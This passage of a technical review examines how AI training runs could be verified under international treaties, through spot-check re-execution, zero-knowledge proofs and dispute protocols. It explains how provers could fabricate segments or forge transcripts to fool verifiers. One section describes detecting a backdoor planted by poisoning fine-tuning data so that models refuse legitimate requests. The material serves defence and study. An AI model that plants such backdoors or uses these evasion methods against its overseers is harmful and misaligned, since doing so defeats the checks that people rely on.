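The formula treats each draw as independent, as if the verifier could pick the same segment twice. A sensible verifier won't, which helps slightly. If a run has $N$ segments and $m$ of them are fabricated, the exact probability is

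$$1 - \binom{N-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

With 10 fabricated segments out of 1,000, 258 draws are enough for 95% detection.

All of this assumes that the draws stay hidden until the prover has committed to the whole run. Nguyen and colleagues point out that SciCheck's epoch-by-epoch commitments can undermine this assumption. If the verifier has a fixed number of draws and announces them after each epoch, the prover will know when none are left and can safely fabricate the rest of the run. They suggest checking each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that the prover can't use past draws to predict future ones.

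The formula also assumes that a fabricated segment always fails when the verifier checks it. This is reasonable if the prover did none of the training in that segment, but a partly genuine segment can pass if the tolerance is loose.

Randomly sampling segments gives a known chance of missing a violation but doesn't guarantee a representative subset, and the chance of a miss is high when the violation affects few segments. If a violator mixed banned data into every batch, every segment would be false, so checking one with a tight tolerance would be enough. But if the violation is confined to one segment, checking $k$ of the $N$ segments has only a $k/N$ chance of catching it.

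The formula also does not cover harmful data that the prover openly committed to, a transcript that the prover found by a shortcut but whose steps are all valid, or a training run that the prover never declared. A treaty would need other checks for these.

### Aiming the checks at suspicious steps

A verifier might try to use fewer draws by concentrating on steps that look unusual. Xia and colleagues tested a more cautious version of the 2021 rule of checking the largest updates. Their auditor takes about 80% of its draws from the 15% of steps with the most unusual reported losses and update sizes, and the rest at random from the remaining steps.

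The results depended on the type of cheating. When the provider quadrupled the learning rate at five of 100 steps, the auditor needed 12 draws for a 90% chance of selecting one of them, compared with 37 under random selection, and the audit took about half as long. When the provider skipped five updates, none of them looked unusual, and the auditor needed 46 draws and 38% more time than under random selection.

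These figures overstate the method's performance, because the researchers calculated the number of draws from the known positions of the violations, which a real auditor wouldn't have. The provider also supplies the losses and update sizes, so it can make a false step look ordinary. Purely random draws are slower in the favourable case, but the provider can't exploit them.

### What SciCheck found

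Nguyen and colleagues published SciCheck in November 2026 as a way for scientists to check one another's training runs. One layer, a statistical judge, compares the submitted statistics with those of the verifier's own reference run. The other, a spot-check, re-executes ten random 50-step segments.

The tests used three small networks. One classified particle-physics data, one distinguished cats from dogs, and one, an autoencoder, learned to reconstruct handwritten digits. Across the 2,700 runs, some scientists trained honestly, while others flipped the signs of gradients, corrupted part of the training data or fabricated 10% to 50% of the run.

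SciCheck's F1 scores were 0.966, 0.906 and 0.976 for the three networks. F1 combines precision, the share of rejected runs that were dishonest, with recall, the share of dishonest runs that the verifier rejected:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A perfect verifier scores 1. In these tests, one that rejected everything would score 0.40. SciCheck rejected no honest runs of the physics and digit networks, but it rejected 4.4% of honest runs of the cat-and-dog network, whose calculations don't repeat exactly on graphics chips. That rate would be awkward in a treaty, because each false alarm would mean wrongly accusing a government.

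SciCheck caught every run with flipped gradients or corrupted data, since both affect the whole run. Only fabricated runs escaped, at roughly the rates the formula predicts for ten draws:

| Share fabricated | Predicted to pass the spot-check | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | At most 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | At most 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | At most 0.1% | 0% |

The highest figure comes from the cat-and-dog network, where 22 of 45 forgeries passed. In 21 of these cases, none of the verifier's ten draws hit a fabricated segment, more often than expected. In the other case, the verifier drew a segment in which 35 of the 50 steps were genuine, and the error was small enough to pass.

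The statistical judge contributed little, since the spot-check alone did as well as both layers together on two networks and slightly better on the third. The judge missed the fabricated runs because they reused genuine statistics. Given one fabricated run and one honest one, the three anomaly detectors the team tried ranked the fabricated run as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, barely better than chance. One of these detectors did work on another kind of cheating, corrupted data, where it was right 98% of the time in the physics network.

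Chang and colleagues had found a similar weakness in an earlier scheme that used six statistics to check transcripts. Their forged transcript matched the honest one on five and looked more honest on the sixth.

SciCheck's forgers were fairly simple. They all used one fabrication strategy, and unlike the forgers of 2021 and 2022, none tried to build a transcript that would survive re-execution. The team drew the segments when each run started and never implemented the public ledger for the commitments. No outside group appears to have tested SciCheck, which is only weeks old.

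### What this would take for a frontier model

Verification in SciCheck took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model once. The verifier's reference run and the statistical judge accounted for nearly all of that time. For the physics network with 300,000 weights, training took about 25 seconds and verification 52 seconds, of which the spot-check took only 0.4 seconds.

The reference run would be infeasible for a frontier model. To check a training run of $10^{25}$ operations, inspectors would need to perform about $10^{25}$ more, and they would end up with a frontier model of their own. Since the statistical judge added so little, a treaty verifier could drop it and keep the spot-check.

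The spot-check scales much better. If the run has 10,000 segments and the verifier checks 299 of them, the check takes about 3% of the original computation, or $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. The verifier would still need secure access to enough chips to run the model.

Storing the checkpoints is harder. For a model with a trillion weights at four bytes each, a checkpoint takes 4 terabytes without the running averages, and 10,000 checkpoints take 40 petabytes. SciCheck reduces this by drawing segments during training and letting the prover delete the other checkpoints. Keeping the start and end of 299 segments would take about 2.4 petabytes. If the verifier selects each segment independently with a probability of 3%, it still has about a 95% chance of catching a prover who fabricates 1% of the run.

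Larger experiments give a better idea of the other overhead. For Xia and colleagues' models with 7 billion weights, making the training exactly repeatable and recording it added 13% to 50% to the training time. Making the training repeatable accounted for almost all of this, while the fingerprints added less than 1%. *Verde* likewise describes the time needed to hash checkpoints as negligible.

*OVIG* measures how much gradients differ between honest runs on different chips and rejects larger differences, so re-executed training doesn't have to match the original exactly. On a language model with 4 billion weights, its checks added 14.3% to the computation. Saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage nearly 2,000-fold. None of the attacks its developers tried against it succeeded. They also tested the 2021 proof-of-learning scheme as outsiders and got past it even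 with a checkpoint at every step. However, *OVIG* relies on most of the committee that re-executes the training being honest, and on financial penalties large enough to make cheating unprofitable. Neither assumption transfers easily to a dispute between rival states.

Liu and Sharma avoid storing full checkpoints by replaying a selected step while its inputs are still in memory. Their system slowed the training of a model with 2 billion weights by at most 19%. But it relies on the disguised program on the trainer's own machine to keep the choice of steps unpredictable.

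For Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues published everything and invited many independent auditors to replay individual steps until together they cover the whole run. This would remove the sampling problem, but a frontier developer is unlikely to publish its data and checkpoints.

These experiments show that committing and sampling can work on real language models. The largest complete audits covered only 100 steps of fine-tuning on models with 7 billion weights, so figures for the overhead of auditing a frontier training run are still estimates.

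### Proof-of-Training-Steps

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, propose Proof-of-Training-Steps to catch, during training, a dishonest developer who plants a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. Single steps are checked as they happen, so the auditor can stop the run at the first bad one.

To save computation, the auditor recomputes only the model's last layer, or the last few, and leaves the earlier layers frozen. This gives the right answer for a single step, because the update to the last layer depends on the weights at the start of the step, which the auditor has. It becomes less accurate over several steps, because the earlier layers should have changed too. The auditor rejects the step if the distance between its last layer and the trainer's exceeds a threshold based on honest repeats of the computation.

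The researchers fine-tuned four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. When they poisoned 10% of a batch, the trigger made the models refuse legitimate requests between 16% and 56% of the time. Checking the last layer alone detected this poisoning in three of the models. In the fourth, Llama 3.2 1B, the difference showed only at 50% poisoning, but checking a few more layers solved this. Secretly adding up to three extra training steps produced even larger differences.

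Checking a step was up to three times as fast as training it. This saves a modest amount of time if the auditor checks every step, but the auditor can instead check a random sample of steps, in which case the sampling formula applies.

Seddik and colleagues acknowledge that the auditor needs the same hardware as the trainer. They haven't tested larger models, training from scratch or reinforcement learning. The method also suits LoRA poorly, because this popular form of fine-tuning trains small add-on matrices and usually leaves the last layer alone. Comparing only the last layers is also a problem for treaty use, because it gives no direct evidence that the earlier layers changed as declared. Nobody outside the team seems to have published a test of the method.

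### Judging a transcript without its training data

Re-execution requires the verifier to see at least some of the training data. In ownership disputes, privacy law may prevent a developer from handing that data to a court, so Chang and colleagues designed a verifier that constructs artificial data instead. It needs only the checkpoints, the training programs and a separate set of test examples of the same kind as the training data.

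The artificial datasets were small: at most 500 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for CIFAR-100, compared with 50,000 real training images in each. The team reports the honest transcript's lead over the strongest forgery at these maximum sizes as a ratio of the accuracy of models trained on the artificial data:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network | 1.19 | 1.17 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.07 | 1.16 |
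| ResNet-34 | 1.09 | 1.41 |

Chang and colleagues see a general trend towards better protection for larger networks and harder datasets, and suggest that the scheme therefore suits commercial models. The evidence for this is thin, because the smallest network had the largest lead on CIFAR-10, and the lead barely changed between the first two networks on CIFAR-100. The six combinations tested also used small image classifiers, so they are weak evidence of how the scheme would perform on a language model thousands of times larger.

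The team acknowledges that it has no strict security proof for the implementation and hasn't tried it on large language models. Most methods for constructing the artificial data were designed for images, and the verifier's work could increase greatly for a model with many more weights. The code is public, so other researchers can attack the scheme, but none of the 2026 designs described above includes a test of it.

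## Cryptographic proofs that training was computed as stated

Despite its name, proof-of-learning does not involve a cryptographic proof. Its designers gave up that guarantee so the scheme could scale because, as Fang and colleagues explain, training was hard to express in a form suited to such proofs. The researchers who forged proofs in 2021 and 2022 therefore refuted only an argument based on experiments.

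A zero-knowledge proof of training guarantees that a stated algorithm, run on a committed dataset, produced a committed model, without revealing the data or the weights, as defined in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023).

### How a proof of training works

Consider a model with a single weight $w$, which predicts $y$ by multiplying $x$ by $w$. Its loss is $(wx - y)^2$, so its gradient is $2x(wx - y)$. Suppose that the weight is 3, the only training example is $x = 2$ and $y = 5$, and the learning rate is 1/4. The model predicts 6, the error is 1 and the gradient is 4, so one training step lowers the weight to 2. The prover can prove this step without revealing the example or the weights:

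1. The prover publishes commitments to the training data and the starting weight, and states the algorithm and its settings.
2. The two sides write the algorithm as arithmetic constraints, which are equations that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. With $w'$ as the new weight, they are
$$p = wx, \qquad e = p - y, \qquad g = 2xe, \qquad 4(w - w') = g$$
3. The prover runs the training, records every intermediate value and commits to those values too.
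4. The verifier sends a random challenge, and the prover answers with a short proof that every equation holds.
5. The verifier checks the answer against the commitments.

If a prover claimed that the new weight was 1, the last equation would not hold, because $4 \times (3 - 1)$ is 8 and the gradient is 4.

Training a real network involves trillions of equations, and one random challenge can test them all. In a simplified version of the test, let $c_i$ be the amount by which equation $i$ fails, which is zero if the equation holds. The verifier picks a random number $r$ and asks for proof that the following sum is zero:

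$$P(r) = c_1 + c_2 r + c_3 r^2 + \dots + c_m r^{m-1}$$

If every equation holds, the sum is zero for every $r$. If any equation fails, the polynomial $P$ equals zero for at most $m - 1$ values of $r$. With a trillion equations and $2^{128}$ possible values of $r$, a false claim passes with probability at most about $3 \times 10^{-27}$. Real systems use more elaborate tests, which let the verifier confirm the result without seeing the individual values or repeating the computation.

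Random re-execution can easily miss a single false segment, whereas a zero-knowledge proof of the whole run covers every operation in every step.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that produces a proof for each training step. Each proof also establishes that the previous one was valid, so the last proof covers the entire run and is the only one a verifier has to check. Its size and verification time don't depend on the number of steps.

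### Exact arithmetic instead of a tolerance

These tests need exact arithmetic. Proof systems therefore use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, much as hours wrap around at 12, and they represent fractions by scaling them up. At a scale of 100, for example, 1.25 becomes 125 and 0.40 becomes 40. Their product is 5,000, which the prover must divide by 100 to get 50, representing 0.50. Since the constraints can't express division directly, the prover supplies a quotient $q$ and a remainder $s$ that satisfy

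$$5{,}000 = 100q + s, \qquad 0 \le s < 100$$

Garg and colleagues report that such corrections, which follow each multiplication, add significant overhead. For functions such as exponentials, many systems use a public table of inputs and outputs and prove that each pair of values appears in it.

Exact arithmetic has no hardware noise, so the verifier doesn't have to tolerate small errors that a forger could exploit. However, AI chips normally train models with floating-point numbers, rounding as they go. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, object that existing proofs therefore describe a different computation from the one the chips performed. A developer could train the model in the proof system's arithmetic, but that is slower. For Garg and colleagues' model, it increased training time from about 1 second to 11.5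 seconds.

### What soundness rests on

A proof system is sound if, for every false statement $x$ and every prover $P^*$ with feasible computing power,

$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } x \text{ from } P^*] \le \varepsilon$$

where $V$ is the verifier and $\varepsilon$ is negligibly small. This guarantee depends on several conditions:

- Nobody can find two datasets, or two sets of weights, with the same commitment.
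- The prover can't predict or steer the random challenges. Many systems have no live verifier and instead compute each challenge by hashing the prover's earlier messages, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transformation. The hash function must then behave like a source of random numbers.
- The equations describe the training algorithm correctly, and the software checks all of them.

None of these conditions depends on how neural networks learn. Fang and colleagues could not settle whether knowing the final weights reduces the computation needed to find a valid training path, but a zero-knowledge proof is sound either way. The question still matters in an ownership dispute, because a thief who found a valid path with little computation could truthfully prove that it led to the stolen weights.

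### Models proved so far

Garg and colleagues, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, and Li and Fan (2025), in *SUMMER*, all built systems that prove complete training steps:

| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | Logistic regression, 1,024 inputs | 70 minutes for the run | Under 350 MB | 27 seconds |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024 | VGG-11, 10 million weights | 22 minutes per step | 1.36 MB | 0.10 seconds |
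| Li and Fan, 2025 | Recurrent network, 12 million weights | 70 seconds per step | 0.165 MB | 0.02 seconds |

Garg and colleagues used 262,144 records to train a logistic regression model, a simple model that predicts a yes-or-no answer from a weighted sum. Ordinary training took about a second, and proving it took more than 4,000 times as long, not counting a preparatory phase that the team did not time. This was still an advance over an earlier attempt to prove the training of a linear model, which ran out of memory with 2,000 records.

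Kaizen is 43 times faster than a general-purpose recursive proof. But at 22 minutes per step, it would take more than three years to prove the 78,000 steps of the 2021 proof-of-learning experiment on CIFAR-10. That experiment also used batches of 128 images, while Abbaszadeh and colleagues used batches of 16.

*zkDL* (2023) reports much faster proofs, taking less than a second per update for an eight-layer network with 10 million weights and batches of 64. The number of weights is a poor guide to the work involved, because an image network such as VGG-11 applies each weight at many positions in an image. Kaizen also does extra work to keep a single short proof of the whole run.

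Proofs of fine-tuning have reached much larger models. *zkLoRA* (2025) describes proofs of LoRA fine-tuning for models with up to 13 billion weights. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only small add-on matrices, so there is less to prove. VeriLoRA, apparently a later version of this system, takes about 250 seconds to prove each step, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, depending on the size of the add-on matrices, and a final proof of 4.1 megabytes that a laptop can verify in 0.18 seconds. These proofs do not cover the far larger training run that produced the original weights.

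### The gap to a frontier training run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, as an example of a frontier model. It has 405 billion weights, about 34,000 times as many as Li and Fan's network. Training it took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips.

The gap in computation is much larger than the gap in size. Training a simple network takes about six operations per weight for each example, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. One update in *zkDL* therefore covers roughly

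$$6 \times 10^7 \times 64 \approx 3.8 \times 10^9$$

operations. The Llama run contains $10^{16}$ times as many. At one second per update, proving it would take over 300 million years on one machine, or about 19,000 years on 16,384 machines. To finish in 100 days on that many machines, proving would have to become about 70,000 times faster.

This estimate assumes that proving time grows in proportion to the computation, which may be wrong for a very different kind of network. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite another estimate, from Baker and colleagues, that proving multiplies the computation needed for training by about 500,000. At that rate, each day of training would need nearly 1,400 years of proving on the same hardware.

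Between 2023 and 2025, the networks in these proofs of full training grew only from 10 million to 12 million weights. Proving time per training step fell from 22 minutes in Kaizen to 70 seconds in Li and Fan's system, but the two systems proved the training of different kinds of network, so the 19-fold difference is not a clean measure of progress. The move to fine-tuning models with billions of weights was a bigger advance, though partly because fine-tuning is easier to prove.

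Proofs of inference, which show that a given model produced a given output, have improved faster than proofs of training. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting that May, describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years, but lists assurance of training as a direction for future research.

### Proving random parts of a large run

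Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a verifier does not need a proof of every operation. In their design, the developer commits to the data, starting weights and training procedure, then publishes hashes of intermediate results during training. Devices on the network cables independently record the traffic between machines. The verifier later picks random steps and random entries in their results, and the developer proves that those entries follow from the committed data and weights.

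The proofs would describe the chips' actual floating-point arithmetic, at about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition. They could also keep a running total of the computing power used and enforce a limit on it. The paper estimates that the design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, and that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years.

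Sampling makes this practical but weakens the guarantee, because the cryptography only prevents the developer from lying about the entries the auditor picks. If the auditor checks 4,605 entries, an error that affects 1% of all entries escapes detection with a probability of about $10^{-20}$, but one that affects 0.01% escapes about 63% of the time.

The design is still a plan, and its performance figures for frontier training are estimates. It covers dense models, which use all their weights for each token, but not yet mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres. The plan lists a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the method that computes gradients, as its riskiest milestone, and states that nobody has demonstrated one for a model with a million weights or more. Kaizen, *zkDL* and *SUMMER* contradict this as a general claim, but it may still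 be true of proofs that reproduce floating-point arithmetic exactly, the kind the design needs.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

An alternative that requires less computation still relies on re-execution but greatly reduces the referee's work. Suppose two parties run the same training program and get different final weights. At some step they must have started with identical weights and ended with different ones, so at least one of them made a mistake or cheated there. The referee only has to find that step and check it.

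In *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh have an auditor repeat the training and compare Merkle roots with the trainer. If the roots differ, they repeatedly halve the disputed stretch of training until they reach the first checkpoint where they disagree. For a run of about 85,000 steps, like Open-1B's, 17 halvings would be enough to narrow the dispute to a single step.

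*Verde* narrows the search further. The trainers first compare hashes of widely spaced checkpoints, then re-run the disputed stretch with closer ones. With 20 checkpoints per round, four rounds would cover 85,000 steps, and each trainer would repeat less than 6% of the training. Once they reach a single step, the trainers compare hashes for each operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee can settle some disputes by checking whether a trainer used the wrong operation or input. Otherwise, it recomputes the disputed operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

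The referee accepts the correct result if at least one trainer is honest, and a false one if all of them are dishonest. If the dishonest trainers all submit the same false result, no dispute begins. *Verde* reports a total overhead of less than tenfold, including the duplicate training, compared with at least 10,000-fold for cryptographic proofs. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes the method as already in use.

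Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, this approach exposes the model and its data to whoever repeats the training. A company can choose an auditor it trusts with both. Two rival governments would find that harder, and the government doing the checking would need enough chips to repeat the whole run.

### How dispute-based methods handle hardware noise

If hardware noise gave honest parties different results, the referee would constantly find disputes between them. To remove the noise, Srivastava and colleagues compute in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each layer. Two chips can still land on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. When rounding to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 becomes 2 but 2.5001 becomes 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

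The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 of these corrections per step, but the trainer can't tell in advance which ones, so it has to keep a much larger log. For GPT-2, the log took about 20 megabytes per step, which would come to 1.7 terabytes over 85,000 steps. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The method took about 6 seconds on a VGG-11 training step like the one that took Kaizen 22 minutes.

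A dishonest trainer who knew which chip the auditor used could choose the rounding directions to get a preferred model. Srivastava and colleagues reply that every model the trainer could get this way is still trained with the agreed data and settings, and that these models differ less than models trained on the same data in a different order. This makes it hard to hide a particular behaviour in the model, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

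*Verde* instead makes every chip add numbers in the same order. With this fixed order, training a Llama model with 1 billion weights took 67% longer on an A100 chip and nearly five times as long on an older T4. That version supported only 32-bit numbers and one chip at a time, whereas developers train frontier models at lower precision on thousands of chips.

*TAO* (2025) lets each chip run at its normal speed and accepts small differences. It sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation, based on mathematical limits on rounding error and measurements of the errors that occur in practice. These tolerances are much tighter than a single tolerance for 100 training steps, because noise has less chance to build up. A forger can still introduce small errors within them, and the attacks that TAO's designers tried don't rule out that such errors could add up to something useful.

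### Where the guarantees stop

A sound proof system can still accept false claims if its software has a bug. Suppose a programmer forgets to require that the remainder in the earlier example be less than 100. The prover could then write 5,000 as $100 \times 20 + 3{,}000$ and report the product of 1.25 and 0.40 as 0.20 instead of 0.50. Every equation in the software would still hold even though the training was computed incorrectly. Independent audits can find such mistakes, as can formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what its designers specified.

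The assumptions can also turn out to be false. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved several conjectures about error-correcting codes that many modern proof systems relied on for security and speed. Fenzi and Sanso (2025) note that several systems in use had settings that depended on such optimistic assumptions. Developers can return to settings with a proven guarantee, but this reduces performance somewhat, according to the security firm zkSecurity. Also in 2025, cryptographers showed that a prover who designs the program being proved can make some systems that use the Fiat–Shamir transformation accept a false result. Developers can respond by restricting the programs or changing how the systems generate challenges.

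These results differ from the forgeries of proof-of-learning because disproving a conjecture removes the reason to trust certain settings but does not by itself produce a false proof. The disproof also gives designers a precise list of what to change.

A proof can also be valid but establish something the verifier doesn't need to know. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, say that proofs of full training require too much computation to be practical for large language models, and prove a model's test score instead. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor chooses test passages, and the developer proves the model's score on them. Proving the main operations of a model with 13 billion weights took 131 seconds for 512 tokens. Although the system's name includes the words "proof of training", the proof doesn't cover the training, so proving time doesn't depend on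 how long the training lasted. A developer who had exceeded a treaty's limit on computing power could therefore pass without cheating.

Even a proof of every training step leaves some claims unproven. If the starting weights came from an earlier run, the proof doesn't count the computing power used in that run unless the rules require a random start or a proof for the earlier model. A proof that the developer used a committed dataset doesn't show that the dataset was free of banned material, though Garg and colleagues note that the developer could prove some properties of the data separately. Suliman and colleagues showed that it is mathematically possible in some networks for two datasets to lead to exactly the same weights. A developer who trained on one could then truthfully prove that the other produces the model, though committing to the data before training makes this much harder. A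 proof about one run also doesn't cover undeclared training elsewhere.

### Scrutiny in the age of AI attackers

Anthropic reported in early 2026 that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to FAR.AI's summary. People had reviewed much of that software for years. A long record without known flaws is therefore now weaker evidence that proof software is secure, unless someone has also searched the software with current AI models. Liu and Sharma made a small start on this by attacking their own system for eight hours with an AI coding agent.

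AI can also help defenders by writing machine-checked proofs. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions. In 2026, AI agents used it to formalise results about the kind of code that Crites and Stewart studied. At the workshop, Adam Chlipala of MIT discussed how cheaper formal verification could help eliminate flaws in software and hardware. For a proof of training, a checker could confirm that the constraints match the training algorithm, which would catch the missing limit on the remainder. It couldn't show that a hash function is secure, or that the proved statement is the one a treaty needs.

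Machine checking helps proof-of-learning much less, because proof-of-learning has no security proof to check. The failed attacks that people made in 2022 are also a poor guide to what attacks AI systems could find now.

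## How far AI treaty proposals depend on proofs of training

Plans for verifying an AI treaty rely only partly on proofs of training. Scientific advisers to the United Nations list four methods of verification: audits by oversight bodies, audit trails that are hard to falsify, hardware that attests to what developers did, and protection for whistleblowers. Only the audit trails resemble a training transcript. If states could forge transcripts, the harm to a plan would depend on what other checks might detect the same false claim and on how much training the treaty allows.

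### One layer out of six

Under Baker and colleagues' plan, the verifier has to check four things: that declared training and use took place as described, that the declared models, data and code follow the rules, that known data centres did nothing else on a large scale, and that no large data centres are hidden. A large scale here means thousands of high-end chips running for several months. The plan could therefore check compliance with a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily with a rule about all of it.

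They then describe six layers of evidence. Any one layer, if complete, should be able to do all four tasks, and several together would back each other up.

| Layer | Evidence about a training run | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what the chips computed | Current chips are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | The best version needs redesigned hardware |
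| Power meters and other sensors | Re-execution on trusted chips | Several technical problems are unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Accomplices may stay loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers from staff | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spying, including on computer networks | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Re-execution belongs to the sensor layer. A power meter can show how heavily the chips were used but not what they computed, so trusted chips check the computation by re-running random segments of the declared training.

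Baker and colleagues warn that a prover might be able to fake results it never computed. When they introduce re-execution, they cite Jia and colleagues and Shavit for the method, and Choi and colleagues for tests against forgery. They don't cite the two papers that reported the forgeries there, so a reader would learn that re-execution might be vulnerable but not that researchers had already defeated it. Their list of open research problems does include detecting code and data designed to fool re-execution.

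Suppose that re-execution, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would each independently catch a false declaration half the time. Together they would miss one false declaration in eight. Without re-execution, the other two would miss one in four, so the plan would be much weaker but would still work to some extent.

Losing proofs of training could matter more in the near future, because the other technical layers aren't ready to replace them. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities for 2024 in the kinds of security technology that the chip layer would use, counting both its own and AMD's. Baker and colleagues calculate that if the security of 4 million NVIDIA H100 chips proved inadequate, replacing them would cost about $120 billion. They consider whistleblower programmes the most ready option, because these need no new technology.

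### How a forged run could hide a real one

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes how re-execution could help show that a known data centre isn't carrying out a large training run. In this method, called compute accounting, the data centre's owner keeps a register of everything the chips do, and the verifier checks it, partly by re-running some of the declared work. If the declared jobs use up nearly all the available chip time, too little remains for a violation.

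Compute accounting gives a treaty violator a reason to overstate some of its training. A state could declare a permitted run that never took place and use the chips for a forbidden one. The chips would draw about as much power as the verifier expected, although detailed patterns in the power use might reveal the false declaration.

A data centre with 10,000 chips has 900,000 chip-days to account for over 90 days. In the strongest of the 2022 forgeries, a false transcript took at most about 1/300 of the computation of the training it described. At that rate, a state could forge the transcript of a 90-day run on all the chips with 3,000 chip-days and have 897,000 left for secret training. That forgery worked on small image classifiers, and a better tolerance rule stopped it. But compute accounting depends on transcripts being hard to forge, so a successful forgery would undermine two of the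 four tasks: checking declared runs and finding undeclared ones in known data centres.

Scher and Thiergart don't mention the forgeries in their report's executive summary. They instead stress that re-running another country's training requires a data centre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues suggest dividing control of such a data centre. The verifier would supply and guard the chips, so that it could trust the results, and the prover would control what information left the building. *Verification for International AI Governance* likewise describes a workable scheme that combines a mutually verified data centre with special-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres.

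Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods they examine to need years of research. But they are fairly optimistic, because physical inspections can often replace missing technology if governments allow them.

### What a proof can't say about undeclared training

A proof about a declared training run cannot rule out undeclared training, meaning training on hardware or in a run that the verifier hasn't been told about. An article in Lawfare argues that privacy-preserving computation would let one country be certain that another had run the correct code on the correct data, without seeing the data. This is right, but the certainty covers only the computations that the other country chooses to present.

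Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will attack whichever task gives it the best chance of escaping. The chance of detecting a violation is therefore roughly

$$P \approx \min(P_{\text{false record}},\ P_{\text{broken rule}},\ P_{\text{hidden use}},\ P_{\text{hidden site}})$$

where each term is the chance of catching that kind of cheating. Suppose a verifier would catch a false transcript 99% of the time but a hidden data centre only 40% of the time. A sensible violator builds the hidden data centre. Improving the proof of training from 99% to 99.99% would then make no difference. The formula is only approximate, because a violator could also spread small violations across several tasks.

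*AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes the United States and China delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, which explains the proposal behind the scenario, each side could be confident that at least 98.5% of the other's chips were in sites it could audit. This would limit how much training either state could hide.

For illustration, suppose a country has a million chips, each of which performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, roughly what an H100 manages in a large training run. The remaining 1.5% is 15,000 chips. They could complete a run of $10^{25}$ operations in

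$$\frac{10^{25}}{15{,}000 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 1.7 \times 10^6 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 19 days. A run of $10^{27}$ operations would take more than five years. So chip audits of this quality couldn't rule out a hidden run at the EU's threshold, but they would make a run 100 times larger very slow. No proof about the other 985,000 chips would change either figure.

Other kinds of evidence address the hidden part:

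- Chip accounting follows samples of chips from the factory to their disposal, which limits how many could end up in a secret site.
- Inspectors can count the chips in known data centres and install cameras to make sure that nobody moves them. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately.
- Power measurements can reveal extra work in a data centre that the verifier already knows about.
- Whistleblowers can reveal a site that nobody was looking for. Baker and colleagues suggest rewards and regular meetings in person between staff and verifiers, so that an employer can't easily silence someone.

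*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorted ten ways of finding unauthorised training and data centres by how much help they need from the suspected country. Some need little or no access, some need the country's permission, and others need special rules for AI hardware. A proof of training always needs cooperation, because the prover has to produce it.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings, because only a few companies make advanced chips. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run across many locations. If they can spread it across sites with around 5,000 chips each, inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

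### What three kinds of agreement would need

Amodo notes that some verification tools can support several rules, while others fit only one. Proofs of training also suit only some rules, so some agreements could do without them.

| Agreement | What the verifier has to establish | Need for proofs of training |
|---|---|---|
| Training stops and large facilities shut down | The facilities are off and no large group of chips is hidden | None |
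| Existing models may run but training is banned | Known chips run only approved models and no large group of chips is hidden | Little or none |
| Training may continue within limits | Every run obeys the limits, known chips did nothing else, and no large group of chips is hidden | High |

A complete halt would be the simplest to check, because an inspector can see whether a data centre is running without knowing anything about its models. In the LessWrong post *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) writes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. He says he isn't an expert, but he is right that better verification would allow the data centres to run again. A halt would also stop every permitted use of the same chips, so governments might accept it only in an emergency.

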